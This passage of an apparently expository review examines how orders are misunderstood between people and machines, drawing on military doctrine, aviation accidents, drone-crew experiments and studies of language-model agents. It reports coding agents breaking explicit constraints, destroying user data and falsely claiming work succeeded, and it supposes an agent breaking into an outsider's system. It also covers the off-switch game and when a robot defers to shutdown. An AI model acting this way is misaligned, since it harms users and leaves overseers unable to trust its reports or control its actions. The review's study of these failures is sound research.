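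The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but it synthesises earlier research and is not a tested instrument. Abbaschian alone coded the nine cases that illustrate it, and six of them are invented or stylised. Nobody has shown that independent coders would apply the labels the same way.

### From intent to words

Some orders go wrong however they are worded, because the sender has not yet decided what to ask for. In one of Abbaschian's invented cases, a manager asks someone to "look into" a client's account before Friday and receives a risk analysis. The manager rejects it but cannot explain what would have been right, then asks for a phone call to the client, and after that for a brief summary to use in a meeting.

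More often the sender knows what she wants and leaves part of it out. People overestimate how well others can see their intentions, and once they know something, they find it hard to reason as if they didn't. In an experiment that Abbaschian cites, people tapped out familiar tunes and greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them. The flood coordinator may have spent the past hour on the telephone about the hospital road, so the purpose of the pump seems obvious to her, but her message includes nothing from those calls.

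Her message also omits the limits on what the truck may do. She would not want it to cross the garden, block the ambulance bay or take fuel from another vehicle, but she has no reason to think of these things while planning for the bridge. A human driver would infer most of these limits from general knowledge of what people object to. The truck has to infer them too, and the order does not specify which ones she would insist on.

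Even a listener who knows what the speaker knows may misinterpret an instruction. In a well-known experiment, a "director" asked participants to move objects on a set of shelves, some of whose slots were hidden from the director. The director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see, but the participant could also see a roll of adhesive tape in a hidden slot. Participants could tell which slots were hidden, yet a substantial proportion reached for the adhesive tape. A machine that keeps an accurate record of what its operator knows could make the same mistake if it interpreted an order without consulting that record.

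### From words to a reading

The receiver has the words and must work back to the meaning. Abbaschian treats this as Bayesian inference, which combines prior expectations with new evidence:

p(meaning | words) ∝ p(words | meaning) × p(meaning)

The term on the left is the probability the listener should give a meaning after receiving the words. It is proportional to how likely the speaker is to use those words for that meaning, multiplied by how probable the meaning was beforehand. Two listeners can receive the same message perfectly and reach different conclusions because they expect different things or have different ideas about how the speaker talks. A listener can also be very confident in the wrong meaning.

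This can happen with a reference such as "the next bridge". In *Ontology, AI, and Human-Machine Teaming*, from the software company Galois, an intern recalls driving with a partner who said to take "the next left". The intern, a Midwesterner, began turning at the nearest junction. The partner, a New Yorker, meant the one after it, and several of her friends from home used "next" the same way. Neither had known that the word could mean anything else. The partner shouted in time to stop the turn, which the coordinator cannot do from her office. A truck that interpreted "next" as the intern did would drive to the wrong bridge without reporting any uncertainty.

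"The spare pump" presupposes that the pump is not in use, which is false if a crew has started using it since the coordinator last looked. People often accept a presupposition without comment and adjust their understanding of the situation to fit it. A truck that did the same would search for whatever best matched the description, and might disconnect a pump that was keeping a cellar dry. In conversation, the listener can object. In one of Abbaschian's examples, a person who is asked "Why did you stop sending the weekly report?" answers that they never stopped.

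A return channel does not guarantee that anyone will use it well. At Tenerife in 1977, a captain in fog transmitted that he was now at takeoff. He meant that the aircraft had begun its takeoff run, but the controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft collided with another on the runway, and 583 people died. The two men had exchanged further words by radio, but these did not reveal that they had understood the phrase differently. People are also less willing to try to repair a misunderstanding when they know that a machine produced the words they are responding to, according to an experiment that Abbaschian cites.

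### What silence about urgency means

The coordinator's message does not mention urgency, and neither did Donovan's order in *Runaround*. Whether a machine can learn anything from this omission depends on the sender's habits.

Suppose the truck initially gives even odds that any order is urgent. It assumes that senders mark 90% of urgent orders with a word such as "urgent" and never mark routine ones. Out of 200 orders, 100 would then be urgent and 100 routine. Senders would mark 90 of the urgent ones, which leaves 10 urgent orders and 100 routine ones without a mark. An unmarked order is therefore urgent in 10 cases out of 110, or about 9%. In symbols:

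P(urgent | unmarked) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

Now suppose that this coordinator never marks urgency, perhaps because she considers every order she sends during a flood important. All 200 of her orders arrive unmarked, and 100 of them are urgent. The chance that an unmarked order is urgent is still 50%, so the missing word should not have changed the truck's estimate. The truck calculated correctly but assumed a convention for marking urgency that she did not follow.

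The truck could allow for this possibility. If it assigns a 50% probability to her following the convention, then on average 55 of her 100 urgent orders would arrive unmarked, along with all 100 routine ones. Its estimate of the chance that an unmarked order is urgent is then 55 out of 155, or about 35%.

These differences can change what the truck does. If treating an urgent order as routine is five times as bad as rushing a routine one, the truck should hurry whenever the probability of urgency is above one in six, or about 17%. At 9% it finishes its other deliveries first, while at 35% or 50% it leaves at once. If the order was urgent, the mistaken assumption about the convention has produced a misunderstanding by Abbaschian's definition, even though every word arrived intact.

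A similar problem arose between an airline crew and air traffic controllers in January 1990, when an Avianca airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. The crash killed 73 of the 158 people aboard, according to the US accident investigator, the NTSB. The first officer had asked for "priority" and wrongly assumed that controllers took this as a request for emergency handling, according to accident findings published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022). The controllers said they did not clear the plane to land immediately because the crew had not used the words "fuel emergency". But an Avianca captain told investigators that the company did not train crews to use specific words in that situation, according to a press report, *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (1990).

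The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and failing to communicate the emergency, and listed the lack of standard fuel terminology as a contributing factor. The radio was two-way, so the controllers could also have asked. The investigators recommended a shared glossary for pilots and controllers, which is the first item in the FAA's *NTSB Recommendations*. When both sides know the standard phrases, the listener can also learn something from a phrase the speaker leaves out.

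### When circumstances change after sending

An order that is clear when sent can be misleading by the time the receiver carries it out. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a supervisor whose instructions other people must carry out later, in a different context. Neither the supervisor nor the designers of a procedure can foresee every local condition. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians using an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules. In 78% of cases, the correct way to solve the problem departed from the prepared plan.

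They also cite research in nuclear power plants that found two opposite errors when events did not fit the procedures. Some operators kept following the rules by rote, while others improvised without the knowledge or guidance they needed to reach the goal. The truck could make either error if it found the bridge under water. It might wait there with the pump, as ordered, or take the pump to another bridge with no information about whether that would help anyone.

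Armies have long faced this problem, and they usually address it by having the commander state the intent behind an order. In the US Army, this statement gives the purpose of an operation and the end state the commander wants, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer applies. The coordinator could write that the pump must keep the road to the hospital open until morning. A truck that could reason about roads and water could then use that purpose to choose another place to pump from.

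The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) states that command and control "is not a one-way, top-down process". The doctrine treats the commander's intent as both a guide and a limit. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. If there is time, they contact the commander and recommend a course of action. If they cannot make contact, or would lose a brief opportunity by waiting, they must act on their own within the intent and report when they can. A stated intent prepares subordinates for times when they cannot reach the commander and the order becomes a one-way command.

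Before an operation, US Army subordinates also explain the order back to the commander. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two such briefings. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and intent, outline their tasks and the end state, and discuss how they will coordinate with other units. In a back brief, they present their detailed plan, including routes, timings, risks and any extra resources they need. A subordinate can repeat an order word for word without understanding it, but a plan shows how they have interpreted it. If the truck could send the coordinator its route, she would see that it had chosen the wrong bridge.

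### How well officers matched their commander's intent

Shattuck and Woods tested how well this works among people. Four US Army battalion commanders and their staffs received a brigade order and wrote their own orders from it, including statements of intent. Each battalion commander had four company commanders, who wrote their own orders and briefed them back. An investigator invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company was blocked from carrying out its specific mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders' statements contained enough information to guide a response in both situations.

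Sixteen company commanders each responded to two surprises, which gave 32 episodes. The battalion commanders first said what they would expect their subordinates to do. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video about their responses, and the battalion commanders watched the videos and judged whether the responses matched their intent.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods rejected six of those. In three, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander thought his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of all responses.

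The stricter figure may be slightly harsh, because stating an intent is meant to let subordinates choose their own means, and a commander who accepts an unexpected solution is not necessarily mistaken. Counting those three episodes as matches, but not the coincidences, gives 14 out of 32, or 44%. By any of these counts, officers who shared a language, a profession and a doctrine often failed to do what their commander wanted.

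They failed even though they had received a statement of intent and had briefed their plans back. The study cannot show how much these steps helped, if at all, because it had no comparison group without them. It was also small, and Shattuck and Woods designed the episodes to make the written plan inadequate. The 34% is therefore a human baseline for surprises, and only weak evidence of how often people carry out ordinary orders as intended.

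The briefings came before the surprises, which probably limited their value. A subordinate can explain a plan perfectly and still not know what the commander would want if the plan failed. Shattuck and Woods suggest checking this with hypothetical situations. For example, the coordinator could ask the truck in advance what it would do if the bridge were flooded.

Some of the failures had little to do with communication. One company commander began a manoeuvre he did not have time to complete. Others misjudged the information they had, waited for more, or kept to their assigned mission while an event nearby endangered the larger objective. Unlike the successful officers, the unsuccessful ones generally did not refer to the commander's intent while reasoning. A clearer statement of intent would do little to help an officer who doesn't consult it.

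### What goes wrong between programmers and coding agents

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed public logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers used a code editor or a command line to give orders to coding agents, which edit files and run commands.

Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to extract possible episodes from each session and then check whether the conversation supported each one, which cut 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two human experts reviewed a random sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 also labelled what had gone wrong in each episode and why. Its labels were compared with those two researchers had agreed on for 100 episodes, and they matched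 84% of the time on what went wrong and 72% of the time on the cause.

In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint the developer had set. In 26.95%, it misread the developer's intent, and 44.10% of those cases traced back to an instruction that left something important open. (An episode could have more than one label.) Underspecified instructions therefore led the agent to misread intent in about 12% of all the episodes.

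In one such case, a developer asked whether they could "paginate" a web page. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. In another, a developer asked why one slide in a presentation was "showing landscape". The agent took the question as a request to change the slide and altered the format of the whole document, when the developer wanted every slide in landscape. This is Abbaschian's illocutionary force mismatch, and the agent could have avoided it by answering the question.

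The developers could reply and the agents could ask questions, so these were not one-way commands. The researchers found the episodes only because developers objected, so they missed errors that developers never noticed or quietly fixed themselves. The percentages are shares of the complaints, not of all orders, and can't be compared directly with the officers' 34%. Developers who publish their sessions may also differ from those who work in private.

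Tang and colleagues' definitions of the causes suggest where better communication could have helped, although the researchers did not test what would have prevented each episode.

| Cause | Share of all episodes | Could a clearer order or a question help? |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.36% | Yes |
| The agent expanded the task | 9.47% | Often, by settling where the task ends |
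| The agent acted before it had examined the project enough | 11.11% | Sometimes, though the missing facts were often in the project |
| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4.30% | A reminder might |
| The agent's default behaviour overrode an explicit preference | 2.44% | Probably not |
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | No |
| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.85% | Unknown |

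Failure to follow a clear instruction accounts for 73.68% of the broken constraints. Some developers told an agent to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark tasks as done only after the developers had approved them. The agents ignored such requests even after repeated complaints. Explaining the request better would not have solved this, because the agents already had it in plain words.

The percentages make the boundary between a broken constraint and a misread intent look sharper than it is. In one episode that Tang and colleagues count as a failure to follow a clear instruction, a developer wanted help with passwordless login. The agent changed the settings in a way that destroyed existing user data, and later proposed changes that would have done so again. They fault the agent for not inferring, once the loss was visible, that it must preserve the data. The first loss looks more like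 a breach of an unstated limit, which a question might have prevented, but the later proposals came after the developer had complained. They also count cases that fit no other category as failures to follow instructions, which may inflate that category.

Agents also misreported their own work in 22.58% of episodes, for example by claiming that a feature worked when it didn't. In more than a quarter of those cases, the agent had broken a constraint. An agent may restate an order correctly in a brief-back, fail to carry it out and then report success, so the person still needs some way to check the result.

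The overall rate of these episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. Agents were improving faster at programming than at doing it the way the developer had asked.

### Whether a fuller order would be enough

Writing fuller orders would prevent some errors. The developer who wanted page numbers could have asked for them. The coordinator could name the bridge, give the pump's serial number and write "urgent", and a standard form with a box for each would make her less likely to forget one. When a gap is recurring and predictable, a form or a glossary is probably better than a conversation, because it takes less effort and works over a poor connection.

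But the sender has to know what is missing. The coordinator leaves out the hospital road because she does not notice that the truck lacks this information, and telling her to be thorough will not make her notice. A question from the truck might, but deciding when to ask is a separate problem. Some senders also have not decided what they want. Developers often refine a request only after they see what the agent has produced, so a full specification at the start would describe a program they later find they do not want.

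More detail can also make an order worse when circumstances change. Shattuck and Woods distinguish an order that prescribes a path from one that describes an acceptable result. In their study, the intent statements often contained very specific methods. A detailed path may include alternatives for problems the commander expected, but it doesn't help with unexpected ones. Once the bridge is under water, one sentence about the hospital road might help the truck decide what to do, even though ten pages about the route to the bridge would not.

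Armies have found that long orders also cause problems. Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, reports that company commanders in training exercises often gave lengthy guidance in their statements of intent. This blurred the line between the intent and the plan and, in his view, led to poor results, though he bases this on observation rather than measurement. U.S. Army doctrine tells commanders not to repeat standard procedures or dictate how subordinates should do a task, but it allows exceptions. For example, the landing phase of an air assault needs precise timing and tight control, while the ground manoeuvre that follows needs less detail.

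This objection carries less weight for machines, since a language model can read a hundred pages of instructions without getting tired. But a person still has to write those instructions and keep them consistent, and the coding sessions suggest that an agent may not follow an instruction it has read. Each added constraint is also another one the agent can break. Longer instructions also cannot settle every case, because rules have what philosophers call open texture, which means that their wording leaves some cases undecided.

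Abbaschian argues that preventing misunderstandings and detecting them are separate tasks, and that progress on one should not count as progress on the other. A more detailed order makes misunderstandings less frequent but does not reveal those that remain. Adding the sentence about the hospital road would help the coordinator, but she also needs the truck to be able to report that the bridge is flooded.

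## Keeping context shared while the work goes on

Once the work has begun, shared context goes out of date because each partner can detect changes that the other can't. The truck has to report the flooded bridge to the coordinator because nobody in her office can see it. She has to tell the truck if the hospital moves its patients out during the night, because the pump then no longer needs to keep that road open, and no sensor on the truck will detect the move.

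The most basic update is a partner's status, meaning what it has finished and is doing now. Its next step is often more useful, because the other partner can still object. If the truck reports that it is about to turn onto the river road, the coordinator has a minute to stop it. An obstacle, such as a missing pump, means the partner needs help or a new plan. Some changes in the situation matter even though they block nothing, such as when a crew clears a shorter road. A change of goal usually comes from the person. Missing it can have serious consequences, because a machine still pursuing the old goal will detect no problem with its progress.

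### Telling a partner before they ask

Team researchers call volunteering information "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". A person can only ask about what she suspects. The coordinator may well ask where the truck is, but it won't occur to her to ask whether the pump has a cracked hose. A partner who volunteers information has to guess what the other needs.

Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, listed three grounds on which a machine could make this guess. The person may have asked for similar information before, her current task may require it, or the machine may predict that it will soon need her help and that she will need to be up to date. For example, a truck that detects rising water could warn the coordinator before it gets stuck, so that she has already looked at the map when it needs a decision. Their message language also includes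 a "subscribe" request, which one partner sends once to receive all later news on a topic.

### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Experiments in the 2010s tested whether a program could exchange information well enough to serve in a crew. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe three of them. In each, a crew of three flew one simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. The navigator planned the route and had to send the pilot the restrictions at each target. The pilot and photographer had to agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good. A late message at any point could spoil the photograph.

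In the first experiment, which had no machine in the crew, ten crews spoke over an intercom and ten typed. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. The speaking crews scored higher on every mission, but by too little to rule out chance. Crews with shorter delays tended to score higher.

In the second experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 crews that their pilot was a computer, although all the pilots were human. Both groups scored about the same. The crews who had heard that the pilot was a computer sent more suggestions, 696 against 511, which the researchers took as a sign that people want to control automation. But that difference was not statistically reliable either, and 90% of the navigators and photographers in this group later said, in answer to a leading question, that they had suspected a human. A clearer finding was that members of both groups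 volunteered their own status more often over the five missions. They also asked about each other's status less often, from 12.5 times in the first mission to 8.3 in the last, though this trend was weak.

The third experiment used a real synthetic pilot, a program built on a computer model of human thinking called ACT-R. It read and wrote typed messages and had a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it had trouble with the many ways people phrase things, so the experimenters gave its teammates a template to follow. Ten crews flew with this program and ten with a novice human pilot. In another ten, an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

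| Pilot | Average crew score | Trend over the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 293 | Fell |
| Novice human | 249 | No significant change |
| Experimenter with a script | 398 | Rose |

The gap between the synthetic and novice crews could be due to chance. In the journal version, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues concluded that crews with the program did as well as all-human crews on whole missions but processed individual targets less efficiently.

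In 120 test runs with simple software as its partners, the program had scored 889 as a pilot, against an average of 767 for people. With human teammates, it scored below the novices. Its crews asked for information more than they volunteered it, and in four missions the program stopped interacting altogether, even when its teammates sent well-formed messages on time. The researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. Norberg, Gluck and Seale (2023) list the program's known weaknesses in *Actively Building Context (ABC)*, a report for the US Air Force. The program had difficulty anticipating what its teammates needed to know, and when nobody wrote to it, it went through its sensor data at random.

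The crews that worked with the experimenter did best, and the experimenter's script was full of questions, so the result does not show that asking is bad for a crew. The script had the pilot ask when the crew needed the answer. Timing is therefore a plausible explanation for the difference, but the experimenter was also a more skilled pilot, and the design cannot separate the two effects. A current language model would handle free wording far better, so that part of the result is out of date, but anticipating what a teammate needs is a different skill that fluent language does not guarantee.

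### What a message costs and who should pay

A message takes time to write and read, interrupts other work, and may occupy a radio channel that somebody else needs. Among the 20 crews in the second drone experiment, those that sent more messages tended to score a little lower, with a correlation of −0.34. With so few crews this may be chance, and crews in trouble probably send more messages. But in the research on human teams that Norberg and colleagues review, teams under high workload also do better when they communicate less often, while teams under low or moderate workload do better when they communicate more often. Hierarchical teams do better with less communication too, perhaps because their members know each other's roles well enough to predict what everyone will do.

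The best policy for sharing information therefore depends on the partner and the connection. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend that a machine on an unreliable network send relevant information whenever it has a connection. On a reliable network, it can wait until the person is less busy. Underwater mine-hunting vehicles are out of contact for much of their work, so they and their crew need an advance plan for what each will do if something unexpected happens.

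The TNO group designed software to make such choices, and meant it to be "pluggable". Developers would add it as a separate social layer between the drone and the person, leaving the drone's programs for flying and detecting objects largely unchanged. One module in this layer rates how relevant an event is. A possible hostile contact ranks above a friendly civilian, and anything the person has asked about ranks high. Another module estimates how busy she is and what she already knows. A third uses both results to determine whether to tell her, and whether to use text or voice.

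The layer also handles what the group calls work agreements. One partner proposes an obligation or a prohibition, such as a duty to notify the soldier of potentially hostile targets, and the other accepts or rejects it. These agreements let partners draw conclusions from silence that they otherwise couldn't. If the truck has agreed to report water on the road and stays silent, the coordinator can infer that it has seen none, provided that the link and the sensors are working.

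Connecting the layer to a machine is the hard part. Developers need to write a translation between the shared vocabulary and the program's own variables, so that a prohibition on left turns switches off something specific in the drone's software. This is feasible if the program has a variable for turning left, but a neural network spreads each concept over many elements, and in 2019 the group considered translation for such systems an open question. Language models have since made it easy to instruct a network in words, but they offer no comparable guarantee that a particular sentence will switch off a particular behaviour.

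The group's prototype was a simulated swarm of drones guarding a military base. While nothing is wrong, the commander's screens show only a small round avatar. When a suspicious contact appears, camera feeds open so that he and the drones can classify it together, then close afterwards. This saves his attention during quiet hours, but leaves him knowing little about the situation when he has to make a decision. The designers recognised that he would have to catch up quickly, but they demonstrated the prototype without reporting a test of how well commanders did this.

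Norberg and colleagues propose a different kind of agent, one that listens to people talking to each other and steps in when their contexts diverge. It would keep track of what each speaker knows privately and what both know because somebody said it aloud. It would also estimate how easily each could recall a fact, based on how recently and how often it had come up and how striking it was. Even a fact that both people had heard an hour ago might need repeating. The agent was only a conceptual model when the report appeared, and nobody had built it.

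Their main example is from June 2014, when an American B-1 bomber killed five US soldiers and an Afghan soldier. In their account, which draws on press coverage of the military's investigation, troops on the ground were marking their position with strobe lights, which they and the air controllers wrongly believed the bomber could detect. When a controller asked the pilots whether they could see strobes, they answered "negative". They meant that they had no way to see them, but the controller apparently understood that no friendly troops were in the target area. Officers involved have given other accounts of that night. An agent with a database of aircraft equipment could have noticed that people kept mentioning strobes even though the plane could not detect them.

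This is persuasive in hindsight. Before the mission, the bomber's lack of a strobe detector was one fact among thousands, and the agent would have had to pick it out from the conversation. The repeated talk of strobes might have been enough for it to do so. But like the agent that Wray and colleagues proposed, this one would have to ignore many discrepancies, and there is no estimate of how often it would interrupt people needlessly. It would also miss anything nobody mentions, so Norberg and colleagues want to give it the mission plan and briefings beforehand.

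### Showing the work instead of describing it

A display can reduce the number of messages the partners need to send, since the person can look at it when she has time. The most informative displays show the machine's plan, the reasons for it and the expected outcome. The truck's display might show a mapped route to the second bridge and a note that the first bridge is under water, with the time of that reading. It might also show that the truck is expected to arrive at 21:40 and have the pump running by 22:00.

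These can expose different mistakes. The line on the map would show the coordinator that the truck had chosen the wrong bridge. The note might show that it was using that morning's reading. If the truck predicted that the pump would empty somebody's cellar, she would know that it had the purpose wrong, even if the route looked right. More detail is not always better, though. Research cited in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) suggests that how much an explanation helps depends on the user's expertise and how much else they have to think about.

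Their own experiment tested something simpler, a view of the work so far. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and then four more with GPT-4.1, a language model that could also interpret images. In each pair, a helper saw the target pattern and a worker had 24 pieces, four of which belonged in it. Many pieces looked alike, so the two had to agree by text on which ones to use and where to put them. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half of the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's board whenever the worker reported a move.

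Pairs of one person and GPT-4.1 completed significantly more puzzles correctly with the shared view than without it. In earlier experiments with two people, partners who could not see the work made up for it by describing things in more detail and checking more often. Surprisingly, the pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words without the view as with it. When the person directed and the model placed the pieces, both clarified and corrected less if the person could not see the board. They mostly accepted what the other had written and moved on.

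The transcripts suggest some reasons. When one person placing pieces asked, "is that right?", the model replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next piece, though it could have asked what the board looked like. In another pair, a person told the model to rotate a piece after placing it, and had to repeat the correction when the piece came up again in the next puzzle. People also began using the model's identification numbers for the pieces, so they adapted to it more than it adapted to them. Poelitz and colleagues used only one model, now well out of date, and caution that others may behave differently.

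Here, fewer corrections came with more errors, presumably because the helper could not see what needed correcting. A person supervising a machine through text alone should therefore be wary of taking a smooth conversation as a sign of mutual understanding.

### When partners confirm what neither has seen

A conversation can also create agreement about something false. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had two language-model agents do chores in a simulated house. One controlled a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid, and only the humanoid could do things like clean objects or switch them on. They started in different rooms, and each knew only what it had seen or what the other had told it. In one condition they worked in silence. In another, an agent had to use a turn to send a message instead of acting. In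 a third, sending a message didn't use up a turn.

| Condition, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tasks completed | Rate of identical actions | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Messages cost a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |

Talking almost stopped the agents from choosing the same action on the same object at the same moment, yet they completed fewer tasks. The drop in success also appeared with two other models, though it was small for one of them. (The size of the sample behind these figures is unclear. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give it as 80 tasks, but 70.6% is not a whole number of tasks out of 80.)

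In one task, a robot and a humanoid completed 83% of the work without exchanging messages, but none of it when they could send them. They had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put everything on a dining-room chair. In the run with messages, the robot began by reporting that the kettle was already in the entryway. The humanoid confirmed that this part was complete, although it had just failed to find the kettle. When the robot then said it could not find the kettle, the humanoid corrected it and said they had moved on to the lamp. They gave up on the lamp and the backpack. At the end, the humanoid announced that it was placing the kettle on a chair, but neither agent had ever found a kettle.

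About two thirds of the objects that the agents named in their messages were ones neither agent had seen at the time. The count includes proposals, such as looking for the kettle, so it doesn't measure how many statements were false. In the costed condition, only about 12% of mentions were of objects that the sender had seen and the receiver had not.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also measured how far the agents' knowledge overlapped:

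overlap = things both agents know of / things at least one of them knows of

The overlap between what the two agents had seen for themselves by the end of a task was 0.92 when they worked in silence and 0.67 when each message used up a turn. Some of that drop is harmless, since an agent need not search a room that its partner has described. Adding what each agent had heard from the other lowered the overlap to 0.51, although it should have raised it. When the researchers left out mentions of things neither agent had observed, hearing from each other raised the overlap by 0.19. They conclude that mentions of unobserved objects cancelled the benefit of talking.

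The measure exaggerates this, because when one agent writes about an object to the other, the object is added to the reader's knowledge but not to the writer's. If neither has seen the object, mentioning it therefore counts as a difference between them, even if both now believe it exists. In the kettle task, the two agents shared the same mistaken belief, so only checking their beliefs against the house itself, rather than against each other, would have caught the mistake.

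Letting the agents send messages without using up a turn did not help. They sent more than three times as many messages, and repeatedly sent near-identical status updates. When a message used up a turn, the agents had a reason not to repeat themselves. A small penalty for messaging can therefore be useful, though the agents still did worse when messages used up turns than when they sent no messages.

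Talk had the opposite effect in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), in which Yao, Zou and Hawkins had pairs of newer models share a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time, and if they ordered more than the supply, both got nothing. When their goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63% of the best possible joint reward if they could talk, compared with 18% if they could not.

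The difference between the two experiments probably comes from what the agents could tell each other. Each negotiating agent's instructions listed its own projects, so it could report true information that its partner had no other way to learn. The household agents could find most things by walking around, and much of what they wrote was guesswork.

The negotiators still had trouble with repair. After exceeding the supply, they repeated the same orders only 0.6% of the time, but when an agreement had merely been worse than it could have been, they repeated it unchanged in 29% of cases. Much like the puzzle pairs, they fixed failures that the game made obvious and often left the others alone. Some agents also agreed on a split and then ordered something else. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the conversations, and it identified abandoned agreements in 42% of the rounds that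 exceeded the supply, though its labels matched human judgments only moderately well.

Yao and colleagues then gave one pairing of models full information about each other's projects before they talked. The pairs exceeded the supply less often, and their joint reward rose from about 80% to 85% of the maximum, but they reached the best possible result no more often than before. They repeated poor agreements twice as often and abandoned agreements at almost the same rate. Each agent could solve the allocation problem alone when it had all the information, so the remaining failures occurred because the agents did not keep using the context they shared, not because they lacked information or reasoned poorly.

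### An obstacle left out and a setting wrongly described

Shared context can also fail because a machine leaves something out. Suppose a person asks an agent to summarise five files, but one is missing. The agent summarises the other four and does not mention the gap. The person will assume that all five files were there and has no reason to ask, so the agent has to report the missing file unprompted.

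If the agent can report obstacles but doesn't do so by default, a standing instruction to report them might be enough. That would be easier than fixing the synthetic pilot, whose designers would have had to build the ability first. But the same model might then report obstacles in one product and not in another, depending on instructions that the user may never see.

People can also supply false context. Suppose testers tell an agent that it is working in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If the agent relies on their description and ignores signs that its surroundings are real, it may break into an outsider's system.

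While the testers don't know about the error, the agent may be best placed to notice it. A short message reporting the evidence and asking whether to continue would cause almost no trouble compared with an intrusion into a stranger's computers. But a channel for such messages helps only if the agent treats the evidence as worth reporting. A careful agent would also stop when the evidence appeared, even if no one was there to answer.

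## When a machine should ask what was meant

A machine that can ask questions still has to decide whether each one is worth asking. Every question takes some of the person's time and delays the work, and a machine that asked about everything would be little better than remote control. One way to decide is to compare the expected value of acting on the most likely reading of the order with that of making a clarification request, a question that settles what the order means before the machine acts.

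Suppose the coordinator's truck can now reply to her. It assigns a 70% chance to "the next bridge" meaning the upstream bridge and 30% to the downstream one. A delivery to the right bridge scores 10, a delivery to the wrong one scores −20, and asking a question subtracts 2.

Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Asking first: 10 − 2 = 8

If the truck's most likely reading has probability p, acting on it is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. This reaches 8 when p is 28/30, so the truck should act without asking only when it is at least about 93% sure.

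The 30 is the gap between a right and a wrong delivery. The truck should ask whenever

(1 − p) × gap > cost of asking

The threshold therefore depends on the stakes. If the truck could easily turn round, so that a wrong delivery scored only −2, the gap would be 12 and the truck could act without asking once it was 83% sure. If the wrong road might lose the truck and the pump, at a score of −500, it would need to be 99.6% sure. The threshold also depends on how much asking lowers the score. At 70% confidence, an answer raises the expected score by at most 9 points, so if the coordinator were asleep and the delay took off 12, the truck should drive upstream without asking.

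The coordinator's answer can also be wrong, perhaps because she misreads the question. If that happens one time in ten and the truck does as she answers, asking yields

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) − 2 = 5

At 70% confidence, the truck should still ask before acting, but it can now act without asking once it is about 83% sure. It should also be careful with a surprising answer. If she picks the downstream bridge, which the truck thought unlikely, it can be only 79% sure that she meant it. Driving there is then worth 3.8, while checking once more is worth 5, provided a second answer would not repeat the first mistake. If she picks the upstream bridge, checking again gains nothing, because no single further answer would change where the truck goes.

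These numbers are invented, and a real machine needs a source for its own. If the truck estimates a 95% chance that it is right but is right only 70% of the time, it calculates an expected value of 8.5 for acting, skips the question and gets 1 on average. It may also have left out the correct interpretation. If the coordinator meant a third bridge, asking "upstream or downstream?" helps only if she rejects both.

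### Why an uncertain machine has a reason to defer

So far the truck asks because its designer has told it to weigh up questions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how a reason to defer can follow from the machine's goal instead. Its model is a simple assistance game, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and others had defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot play together and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ. Only the human can observe θ, but both know at the start how likely each value is. The robot therefore tries to get what the human wants without knowing exactly what that is, and it can treat her actions as evidence.

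In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off, which scores 0.

The truck's plan to drive upstream scores 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 1, as before. If the truck proposes the plan and waits, the coordinator allows it when it is right and stops it when it is wrong:

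0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might do good and might do harm. (A free question would be worth 10 here, because an answer also tells the truck where else to go, and a veto only stops it.)

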